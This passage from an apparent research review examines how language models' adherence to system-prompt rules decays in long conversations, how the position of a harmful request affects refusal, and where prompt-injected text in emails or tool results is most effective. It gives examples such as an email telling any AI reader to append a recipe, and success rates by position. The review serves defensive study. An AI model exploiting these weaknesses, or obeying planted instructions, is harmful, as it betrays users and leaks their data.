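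Mistral's results are harder to reconcile with dilution. From turn 10 onward, adding about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions left its compliance with the bullet-point ban the same or slightly higher. Gamage found that across all models, token count predicted failures and turn number didn't, but in Mistral, turns seem to have mattered more. However, many chat templates put tool descriptions at the start of the context, where they add length without moving the rules further from the reply.

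*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn chats, using 1,446 rules about form and style extracted from real conversations, such as a ban on pronouns. When the user gave a single rule in the first turn, average accuracy in following it fell by 26% by the last turn. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, the drop was at most 12%. A second model judged compliance and was correct on about 94% of answers with known labels.

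In another version of the test, the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so a long context does not in itself prevent a model from following a rule. Accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first turn. If dilution were the only cause, a rule introduced at turn 41 would start out weaker than one introduced at turn 1, because 40 turns of text already precede it. It would also fade more slowly, because a few more turns barely change its share of the context.

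Imitation explains the pattern better. After the user replaces a rule, the context is still full of the model's own replies that ignore the new one. Once the user's instruction is no longer the latest message, those replies pull the next one toward the old style. Imitation could also explain why Gamage's required phrases persisted. Every reply with the incident number is an example for the next one, but a reply without bullet points doesn't show that their absence is deliberate. Once a bulleted list appears, it becomes an example too.

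Gamage considers imitation as an explanation and objects that, if it were the only cause, required phrases would have been common from turn 5. But examples to imitate take time to accumulate. In the control arm, Nemotron included the incident number in 37% of reports at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25, and its use of "STATUS:" rose from 57% to 100%. We would expect these increases from imitation but not from dilution, which should cause a decline.

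*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test because it removes the models' own histories. Each of 14 models wrote only the final reply in a conversation whose earlier replies came from a strong model. Between four and ten turns, the length of the conversation had no detectable effect, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. Adding rules did hurt performance, and with three rules to satisfy, most models succeeded about a third as often as with one. The lack of a length effect is consistent with imitation, but ten turns may also be too few to reveal a decline. A better test would repeat Gamage's late turns with an error-free history, which Gamage leaves to future work.

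*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent's correct decision on one item makes it more likely to break a rule on a similar item in the same session. For example, an agent that has rightly forwarded one document might then forward a confidential one that looks like it.

According to *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a model can still recite a rule after the rule has stopped controlling its replies. Asking a model whether it remembers its instructions is therefore a poor check on whether it will follow them.

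### Rules that protect something

Evidence about privacy rules is closer to the shop's situation. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families and found that leaks of sensitive information increased up to threefold from one-turn to six-turn conversations. More capable models leaked more. *MAGPIE* (2025) placed agents in group chats of up to ten rounds and gave them explicit instructions about the penalties for revealing private information. Even the strongest models failed to follow the instructions, and in almost a quarter of cases they leaked information nobody had asked for.

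Neither result shows that the rules lost force, because a longer conversation has more chances for a leak. If the risk of a leak were 10% at every turn, 47% of six-turn conversations would contain at least one. To show that the rules lost force, an experiment has to compare the risk at a late turn with the risk at an early one.

In *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), an automated adversary tried to extract private information over many rounds, and the risk of disclosure fell after the first several rounds instead of rising as the conversation grew. Some risk remained for dozens of turns. The paper suggests that the models grew more guarded once the adversary's intent was obvious. Selection could produce the same decline, since the conversations most prone to leaks would have leaked early.

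Trained refusals can also weaken during long adversarial conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that in one set of conversations, the share of safe responses from GPT-OSS-20B fell from 46% at turn 11 to 28% at turn 101. By turn 101, the context contained earlier adversarial requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies, but the paper does not claim that accumulated context was the only cause of the decline.

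Among agents doing office work, being told to keep going may affect rule-breaking more than the number of turns does. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compared runs in which the software told an agent to keep going until it finished with matched runs without that instruction. In 439 pairs, the agent broke a rule only in the run with the instruction, and half of those violations happened before any follow-up prompt. When the follow-up was just a marker, with no instruction to continue, 23 of 24 comparisons showed no significant difference in violations from runs without the instruction. Gamage's later turns were requests to continue the investigation, so some of the decay there might come from the requests themselves.

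A prohibition can also hold in a long session. *Governance Decay* (2026) gave agents organizational rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, followed by a long run of harmless tasks and then a request that would break the rule. The paper mainly studies what happens when software summarizes the conversation and leaves out the rule. This raised violations of the email ban by an average of 62 percentage points across seven models, so the average violation rate with the rule still in the context was at most 38%. Agents mostly followed the rule, even though their general training would not have led them to avoid an ordinary email.

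Together, these studies make it plausible that some real safety rules weaken as conversations grow. However, none reproduces Gamage's result by putting a security rule in the system prompt and making the same request at different depths in the conversation.

### Restating the rules

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rules later in the conversation. Gamage proposes doing this before a model reaches its Safe Turn Depth, the turn at which compliance with the bullet-point ban drops below 50%. For Mistral Large 3 in the dilution arm, compliance was 53% at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13, and linear interpolation gives a depth of 10.6 turns. Gamage therefore advises restating the rules at least every ten turns, or ending the session after about 15,000 tokens.

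The measure's name is misleading, because a model that breaks a rule half the time is not safe. Mistral was already breaking this rule in 27–50% of reports at turn 5. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.0 to 16.7 turns. For Qwen 3.5, Gamage gives 7.1 turns, but that figure matches the control arm. The definition specifies the dilution arm, where compliance was 10% at turn 5, so there is no safe depth within the range tested. Gamage states in the abstract that restating the rules restores compliance, but the paper reports no trial of this.

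Li and colleagues inserted the system prompt again, with a set probability, before each of the user's messages. This reduced drift, especially in later turns, but used a substantial part of the context window. According to the dilution formula, a second copy of a 200-token rule in a context of 100,000 tokens would raise the rule's share of attention only from about 4% to 7%. If restating helps more than that, it is probably because the new copy is recent or reads as a fresh instruction.

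In the most detailed trial, *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who talks to a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every fourth turn, four models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the persona had largely disappeared. The persona was an instruction to show certain behavior, so its loss is another reason to doubt that requirements persist in general.

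The researchers varied what they inserted and when. They inserted either the full persona, a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt, or a correction that a separate model wrote after comparing recent ratings with the first ones. On the fixed schedule, they inserted text after turns 8, 16 and 24. On the adaptive schedule, they did so after any rating from turn 8 to turn 24 that differed from the first by about 4.3 points or more. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline after turn 8.

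| Intervention | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every method of restating the persona helped, but none stopped the drift. Leins and colleagues found no evidence that adaptive timing worked better than a fixed schedule. It also took more insertions, with a median of four for the full persona and five for the short reminder, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Repeating the full text worked somewhat better than pointing back to it, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers analyzed strong and moderate personas separately.

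Each insertion helped only briefly. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals in which the model had just received the full persona again, and fell by an average of 5.2 points over the others. This exaggerates the contrast, because the other intervals include the initial drop before any insertion. The software also removed each insertion after one reply. A restatement that stayed in the conversation might help for longer, but it would use more of the window.

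The 87% figure calls for caution because the correcting model saw ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score. It may have taught the student to score well on the scale without making the persona more faithful overall. It also saw the recent conversation, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that context from that of the ratings. The method requires additional model calls and a monitor that can detect drift. If the rule is a prohibition, a monitor that can recognize a violation could block the reply, which would be safer than correcting the next one.

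Leins and colleagues delivered their insertions as user messages that began with the word "System:". A deployed model that learns to obey such messages may also obey a stranger who writes the same word in an email. An operator who wants to restate rules therefore needs a channel that outsiders can't imitate.

### Raising attention to the system prompt

If a rule fails because it gets too little attention, another remedy is to increase that attention directly, as Li and colleagues do with a method called split-softmax. At each step, it increases the total share of attention that a head gives to the system prompt from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. It scales the system prompt's weights up and all other weights down so that the total remains 1. With k = 0.8, a share of 4% becomes 7.6%, and with k = 0.5 it becomes 20%. The proportions within the system prompt stay the same, so an important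 rule gains no advantage over the sentences around it.

Split-softmax, repeating the system prompt, and classifier-free guidance all made Llama-2-chat-70B follow its instructions better but do worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Classifier-free guidance runs the model with and without the system prompt and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax did as well as the other two methods or better overall. It was stronger than repetition early in the conversation and weaker later. Guidance worked very well in the first round, but the benefit didn't carry over to longer conversations. The comparison used only five system prompts, paired with one another in 20 ways.

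Xiang also tested whether the bonus to attention scores that slowed a prompt's fading, known as a logit bias, makes models follow instructions better. The bonus is

s × ln((q + 1) / P)

where P is the length of the prompt, q is the position of the token that the model is processing and s sets the strength. The bonus grows with the context. With a 50-token prompt, s = 0.5 and q + 1 = 2,000, the bonus is about 1.8, which multiplies the weight of each prompt token relative to other text by about 6.

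A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters received the system prompt "answer only in French" and had to write 2,048 tokens. Without the bonus, 31% of its outputs were entirely in French, compared with 94% at a bonus strength of s = 0.5. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the share rose from 84% without the bonus to between 94% and 100% with it. In eight-turn conversations where the user wrote in English, the larger model stayed in French throughout 78% of conversations without the bonus and 84% or 91% with it, depending on the strength. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so these last differences could be due to chance.

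A constant attention bonus worked about as well as one that grew with the context and had the same average strength. Extra attention to the instruction evidently helped, but the experiment gives no reason to think that offsetting dilution token by token is the best way to add it. Once the first reply is right, a model can also keep following a rule about language by imitating its earlier replies, so the result may not apply to a ban on disclosing something that rarely comes up.

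The side effects depend on the bonus's strength. In Pythia-160m, s = 0.5 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.6%, and s = 1 raised it by 16.1%. Calibrating the bonus separately for each attention head raised perplexity by at least 140%. The bonus also made the larger Qwen model talk about its instruction more often. The share of long outputs that did so in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, though much of this was filler the model wrote after finishing its story because the test forced it to continue. In the eight-turn conversations, mentions of the instruction did not increase in late replies. Such mentions are harmless when the instruction is about French, but they could reveal a confidential rule.

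Both methods require control over the model's internal computation, so a company can use them on an open model it runs itself but not on a model it reaches only through a provider's interface.

### Keeping rules apart from the conversation

A third approach changes what the model reads. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the conversation into two memories. A keyword filter and a small classifier check each user message for standing instructions, and the system copies any they find word for word to the front of every later context. It compresses each of the model's earlier replies into eight vectors. When a new message arrives, the system compares it with each past turn. It includes highly relevant turns in full, includes moderately relevant turns with the reply compressed, and leaves out the rest.

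With Mistral-7B as the underlying model, adherence to standing instructions, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 5.76 to 8.18 on a 10-point scale. In conversations averaging more than 60 turns, the general quality score rose from 6.32 to 7.36 and response time increased by 6.5%. In conversations of 5 to 12 turns, response time increased by about 26%. The method also requires training the model further to read the compressed replies.

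In Hong and colleagues' tests, a version of the system that kept every model reply in full scored 6.63 for adherence, while one that discarded them all scored 7.89, close to the complete system. Removing the model's own replies therefore accounts for much of the gain. This fits both leading explanations, because removing replies leaves less text to compete for attention and fewer examples to imitate. It also shows that a rule at the front of the context, far from the next reply, can work well if the text in between is short and relevant.

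The separate memory for rules is still essential. Removing it and selecting past turns only by relevance lowered adherence to 1.95, well below the unmodified model's score. A rule such as "begin every reply with the letter O" has nothing in common with a question about sports, so a search for relevant text leaves it out.

The system's reliability depends on its classifier, which found 89% of the standing instructions in a test set of 200 messages. About 62% of the messages it flagged were standing instructions. False alarms did little damage in a simulation, with adherence at about 7.7, but missed instructions reduced it to about 2. Missing one instruction in nine would be unacceptable for a safety rule. An operator can avoid that risk by writing the safety rules directly into the protected memory, since their text is known in advance. The classifier would then be needed only for rules that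 users add during the conversation. Its false alarms would matter more than they did in the simulation if a user pasted in a stranger's text, because the system could store an instruction from that text as a permanent rule.

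## How the place of a harmful request changes whether the model refuses

A harmful request may come in the last line before the model's reply or 100,000 tokens earlier. How much its position affects refusal depends partly on where in the sequence the model computes whether to refuse.

### The first words of the reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Gemma models, with and without safety training, on 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama-2 opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base models, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the instructions. When the researchers started the base models' replies with a short refusal phrase, those rates dropped to between 1% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The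 base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how to continue a sentence that begins with an apology, so safety training can get most of its effect by changing the first few words of a reply.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a base model complies with a request 70% of the time, and training cuts the probability of a compliant opening to 0.1%. The model will then comply about once in a thousand attempts, even if training did not change how it continues after such an opening.

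To find out whether real models work this way, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each instruction and compared the two models' predictions at every token of it. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

Σ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v, P is the safety-trained model's prediction, and Q is the base model's. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical. It was much higher for the first few tokens of the harmful answers than for later ones. The more of a harmful answer the reply already contained, the more often the safety-trained models continued it, from almost never to more than half the time. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

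They suggest that it comes from the training data. People who write example replies don't start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalize what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes this argument mathematically. It proves that if the base model tends to continue a reply the way it began, the training signal concentrates on the reply's early tokens and stays there as training continues.

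The Llama-2 and Gemma models are old, but *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models. Developers can reduce it, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely safety training makes each token of an unsafe reply, as a difference in log probability. Over tokens 20 to 100 of the reply, the average difference was 3.3 with a baseline method and 9.0 with a new one. If these are natural logarithms, the baseline made a typical token about 27 times less likely and the new method made it about 8,000 times less likely. *ShallowDefend* has the model write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to refuse, and most of the effect of training then falls on the assessment and the decision instead of on an opening apology.

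### The tokens just before the reply

To refuse from the first word, a model has to detect that a request is harmful before it writes that word. The last tokens it reads before responding are the assistant header, which marks the start of the assistant's turn in the chat template.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. The hidden states at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model complied, while those at the end of the template grouped by whether the model refused. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

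The researchers also changed the hidden states directly. Pushing the states for a harmless request in the direction associated with harm made the model answer that the request could cause harm. Pushing them in the direction associated with refusal usually did not. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that in many safety-trained models, refusal depends heavily on information collected at the template tokens. They argue that this dependence makes the models easier to manipulate.

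In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) reinserted the assistant header partway through a reply and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the hidden states at the header's tokens. The training data came from 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, sampled every 25 tokens. Across several model families, the probe distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones at the header with more than 99.5% accuracy. It was consistently less accurate at the last token of the reply.

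The hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations still overlapped right after the user's prompt, where the header normally appears, but they separated as the reply grew longer. Many of the prompts probably had a disguised purpose, so the harm became clear only once the model had started to answer. *HARC* (2026) similarly reports that models detect harmful content while writing it, even if they failed to detect that the request was harmful.

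Re-inserting the header can also bring back a refusal. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the unfinished reply, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards them and the model continues the original reply. Another version skips the extra tokens and stops the reply if the classifier flags the hidden state at the header. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B when its reply already contained 500 tokens of harmful text. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests.

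| Method | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0–1.3% |
| Extra training on replies that turn from harmful text to a refusal | 47–61% |
| Header re-inserted, model continues | 79–94% |
| Header re-inserted, classifier decides | 99.7–100% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text, but re-inserting the header raised this to more than 95%, even after 500 tokens. The classifier rarely stopped harmless replies, flagging at most 1.8% of Gemma's answers on seven ordinary benchmarks. But it needs access to hidden states, and a user may see some harmful text before the next check.

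These results show that the header matters, but they don't show what happens when the request is far from it. At each check, the harmful text is directly before the header, and the classifier may be responding to that text more than to the request. If 100,000 harmless tokens came between the request and the header, there would be no harmful text next to the header.

### Models that reason before they reply

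Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, so whether they refuse can be determined in either part of the text. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models of this kind. When the reasoning was held fixed and only the final answer was generated repeatedly, a model varied much less between refusing and complying. In models trained to imitate a stronger model's output, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused.

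Even in reasoning models, the template tokens can undo a refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal score, computed from the hidden states, through the prompt and the reasoning. In models that did poorly on safety benchmarks, the score stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-thinking showed little or no drop. For a reasoning model, then, the distance that matters may be from the request to the reasoning, because the reasoning can restate the request close to the answer.

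### How distance could weaken a refusal

The header can reflect the harm in a request only if attention carries that information to it. Suppose a request has 50 tokens and each scores 3 higher than the surrounding text. By the dilution formula, the request gets 91% of a head's attention when there are 100 other tokens and 1% when there are 100,000. Training may have taught some heads to score harmful text much higher than that, which would protect the request from dilution. But if the harmful requests used in safety training were mostly short and came right before the reply, training would have done little to teach this over long distances.

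Dilution is the same whether the other text comes before or after the request, but the causal mask makes the two cases differ. Filler after the request can't alter the hidden states where Zhao and colleagues found signs of harm. It can only make that information harder to carry to the header, although filler tokens might also pass some of it along. Filler before the request can change how the model represents the request, but leaves the request next to the header. An experimenter could distinguish these two failures by examining the hidden states at both the request and the header in the same long prompt.

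### Refusals with up to 200,000 tokens of filler

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how filler affects agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark with 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation, and harmless tasks for comparison. The tools are simulated, so the tasks cause no real harm. To keep the tasks easy, they used the versions with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first.

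They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of filler, either before the task (between it and the system prompt) or directly after it. The filler was one of four types:

- random tokens
- fiction unrelated to the task
- encyclopedia and textbook passages on related topics
- descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

The researchers scored how much of each task an agent completed, and a separate language model judged whether the agent had refused. The table shows the results as they added more random filler after the task.

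| Model | Context window | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | fell from about 80% to about 40% or 10% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the limit | fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stayed very high | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the most tested |

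The paper gives conflicting figures for Grok's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens. It is about 10% in the abstract but half the original 80%, or about 40%, in the results section. The rate fell in both accounts, but the size of the drop is unclear.

Grok refused less often, but it didn't become more harmful in practice because its performance on both harmful and harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, it often neither refused nor did the task. GPT-4.1-nano refused more harmful tasks without becoming safer in any useful sense. It also did half as well on harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the refusals. At 800,000 tokens, it refused less often than at 200,000, and its ability to do the tasks had declined further.

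DeepSeek comes closest to showing a real loss of safety. As its refusal rate dipped, its score on harmful tasks rose, and it could still do the harmless ones. But with 44 tasks and as few as three runs of each, the dip was small enough that it could be chance, whereas GPT-4.1-nano's 35-point rise almost certainly isn't.

Some of the refusals may also have come from filters that the hosting companies apply to requests. The researchers accessed the models through commercial services and couldn't rule this out. GPT-5 had a different judge from the other three models, so its refusal rate isn't strictly comparable with theirs.

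All these refusal rates are for filler after the task, where a longer context also puts the task further from the reply, so they can't separate the effect of length from that of distance. Hadeliya and colleagues compared filler before and after the task, but they report only the scores on harmful tasks, and only for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok. They describe the slower fall in scores with filler before the task as better performance, but a higher score on a harmful task means the agent did more of it. Without refusal rates, it's unclear whether the agents refused less often when the task was close to the reply or were better at carrying it out.

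The type of filler also mattered for GPT-4.1-nano. Its scores on harmful tasks were highest with unrelated fiction, followed by related passages, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Since the refusal results come from tests that used random tokens as filler, which rarely occur in ordinary use, they may not predict what happens when real documents or tool outputs fill the window.

### Refusing after the work has begun

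An agent has more than one chance to refuse. It calls a tool, reads the result and takes another turn, and each turn typically begins with a new header. Hadeliya and colleagues call a refusal immediate if it comes right after the task description and delayed if the agent has already called at least one tool. For example, an agent might search for material for a disinformation campaign and refuse only when it is time to post the result.

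A small share of the refusals were delayed, and this share grew with longer contexts, especially for Grok. This suggests that the agent became worse at recognizing a harmful task from its description. The later steps may make the harmful purpose more obvious, or the new header may give the model another chance to refuse.

A refusal rate counts immediate and delayed refusals equally, even though an agent that refuses late may already have collected private data or sent a message. Zhang and colleagues propose running the header check just before an agent acts. This would catch some harmful steps that the agent did not recognize at the start, but they haven't tested it on agents.

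### Requests at the start and at the end

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that models refused harmful requests less often when the requests came at the start of a long prompt than at the end. This fits the idea that models are less likely to refuse a request that is farther from their response. The researchers suggest that in most safety training examples, the refusal comes immediately after the request.

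The finding seems to conflict with Hadeliya and colleagues' comparison, in which agents did more of a harmful task when the request was near the reply. But distance could reduce both a model's tendency to refuse and its ability to do what was asked. If a distant request needs only one written answer, the model may still be able to give it, so the weaker tendency to refuse makes it more likely to comply. A model can more easily lose track of a task with several tool calls, so the loss of ability may matter more there.

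How far the result generalizes is uncertain. The detailed measurements by position come from two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the only other evidence on placement comes from a web-browsing agent that used GPT-4o. Small models are a poor guide to much larger ones, because position effects can change with size even within one model family. They are still worth studying because many companies run them to save money, and their weaknesses affect anyone who uses them.

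### What a refusal rate can hide

A refusal rate may not show whether the model judged the request harmful, missed it, or could no longer do the task.

A model that misses a request usually answers something else. A program that detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" then counts the reply as a failure to refuse, even though it contains nothing harmful. This apparently happened with Qwen2.5-7B in Shah and colleagues' experiment, where the model refused least often but also produced the least harmful content when the request was in the middle of the prompt. Measuring only refusals would make the middle look like the most dangerous position, and measuring only harmful content would make it look like the safest, when the model had apparently overlooked the request.

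A model that can no longer do a task in a long context may say that it can't help, and a judge may count this as a refusal. Such replies could partly explain GPT-4.1-nano's rising refusal rate. A model may instead give a confused answer, which counts as neither a refusal nor a success. In both cases, the apparent safety would disappear if the developer improved the model's handling of long contexts.

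Measuring refusal and harm separately helps. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) scored each reply for typical refusal phrases and, with a safety classifier, for harmful content. In one experiment, the researchers altered a model's hidden states and it refused to list the health benefits of yoga, which shows why both scores are needed. But the two scores can't distinguish a model that missed a request from one that lost the ability to carry it out. To tell these apart, researchers also need to test harmless requests of the same difficulty in the same positions. If the model carries these out well and declines the harmful ones, it has probably recognized the harm.

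### Harm that the model has to infer

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, with no added text and in contexts of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. In one condition the context stated the request in full, and in the others the model had to infer the aim from scattered parts. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and any reply below 5 counted as safe because it didn't fully carry out the request.

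When the request was stated in full, an average of 100% of replies were safe with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. When the model had to infer the aim, the averages were 56%, 43% and 42%. Most of the gap between the two kinds of request was present before the researchers added any text, and it hardly changed between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table's figures for inferred requests are averaged over three ways the parts were related.

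| Model | Stated, no added text | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |

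Gemini 3 Flash accounts for more than half of the average drop for stated requests. None of the other 14 models fell below 91% at 64,000 tokens. These results are much better evidence about capable models than the experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they don't support a general claim that long contexts stop models from refusing. Qwen3-next became safer as the context grew when it had to infer the aim. But all 15 models are older than the strongest ones now in use.

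GPT-oss-20b replied safely to 99% of harmful requests stated in full at 64,000 tokens, but it may have overlooked some of them. When Fu and colleagues gave it harmless requests in the same form, it handled 95% correctly with no added text but only 75% at 64,000 tokens. When it had to infer a harmless aim, it succeeded 95–100% of the time at that length. Its low safety rate of 40–53% when it had to infer a harmful aim therefore most likely reflects a failure to refuse, since it could piece the aims together.

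The position of the parts made little difference for GPT-oss-120b, which stayed about equally safe whether the researchers put them near the start, in the early middle, in the late middle or near the end. This is the most direct evidence that Shah and colleagues' result doesn't extend to every model, though it covers only one model and only harmful aims that the model has to infer. The distance between the parts did matter for GPT-oss-120b. In contexts of up to 16,000 tokens, 86% of its replies were safe when the parts were together and 68% when they were spread out. GPT-oss-20b showed almost no such difference.

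More reasoning made safe replies more common. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b replied safely to 12% of the inferred requests at its lowest reasoning setting, 40% at the medium one and 63% at the highest. Fu and colleagues also classified the reasoning of GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the model worked out the aim without recognizing the harm in 73% of cases, compared with 13% at the highest. Longer reasoning may help because it states the aim in one place, close to the reply, where the model can respond to it much as it would to an ordinary request, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

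Extra safety training only partly carried over to inferred requests. Two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model replied safely to every stated request, but to only 82% and 55% of the inferred ones. They also refused 41% and 36% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 2% before the training.

A simpler remedy was to add a system prompt instructing the model to consider whether the combined information could cause harm. For inferred requests, this raised the average share of safe replies from 20% to 76% in GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% in GPT-5.2. It also worked in long contexts, raising GPT-oss-20b's share from 40% to 95% in the hardest condition at 64,000 tokens. An instruction at the start of the context can evidently still affect how a model treats a request tens of thousands of tokens later, at least within a single exchange. The prompt also increased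 GPT-5.2's refusals of sensitive but harmless questions from 2% to 13%, while GPT-4.1 refused slightly fewer than before.

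## Where injected text has most influence

In the refusal experiments, the harmful request was the user's own task, whereas injected text comes from an outsider and the user may never see it.

### How a planted instruction takes effect

Suppose a customer's email to an online shop includes a line telling any AI system that reads it to end its reply with a recipe for lemon cake. When an employee asks a model to summarize the email, the model calls its mail-reading tool, and the surrounding software runs the tool and appends the email to the context. The model then continues from a context that contains both the employee's request and the line about the cake. Labeling the email as a tool result doesn't stop the model from acting on an instruction inside it. If the summary ends with a recipe, the injection has worked without anyone breaking into a computer or altering the model. If the model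 can also send mail, the same failure could disclose a customer's address.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that combines 97 agent tasks, such as managing email and booking travel, with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of them.

An injection can fail without the model recognizing it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined failed injections in which the agent had definitely read the planted text. GPT-4o ignored the text in 81.3% of these cases, tried to comply but failed in 18%, and refused in 0.7%. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% and refused in 33.2%.

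In this research, "position" can mean how far into a document the injected text is, which tool call in a chain returns it, or where on a page or in a project it appears.

### Position within a document

In AgentDojo, planted text worked best near the end of a tool result, with an average success rate of up to 70% against GPT-4o. AgentDojo defines the text's relative position as M/N, where N is the number of tokens the tool returns and M is the token at which the planted text ends, so text that fills the entire result is also at 100%. In the Slack tasks, attackers controlled a large share of the tool output and 92% of attacks succeeded, so some of the apparent advantage of the end may come from having little other text around. The tasks also determined where the planted text appeared, and the benchmark had no way to test the same text in other positions.

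Guo and colleagues placed identical injected text at the start, middle or end of the file, message or web page that carried it, and counted only runs in which the agent had read it. In tasks built from AgentDojo, GPT-4o followed the text 39.5% of the time when it was at the start, 40.1% in the middle and 51.2% at the end. The differences were much smaller for GPT-5.4, whose rates, in the same order, were 12.6%, 11.1% and 13.0% in coding tasks and 2.3%, 3.3% and 5.7% in office work.

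*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested planted text in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The text was meant to bias how the model handled the document. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 synthetic documents per task.

| Task | Attacker's goal | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | A score of 8 or 9 out of 9 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
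| Résumé screening | The candidate is shortlisted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | The summary includes a link | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | The model approves the change | 53% | 85% | 87% |

Only code review shows a large effect of position. With 100 documents, the margin of error can be almost 10 percentage points either way, so the difference for email could be chance. The résumé attack succeeded too often for position to matter.

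Closeness to the reply alone doesn't explain these results. Guo and colleagues suggest that text at the end works better because it is nearer the agent's next action, but in code review, text in the middle worked about as well despite being much further from the reply. There was also no drop in influence in the middle. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier, legitimate instructions are less likely to override text that comes later. The injection points differed in more than position. In the email task, for example, the "middle" was inside an attachment, while the start and end were the first and last sentences.

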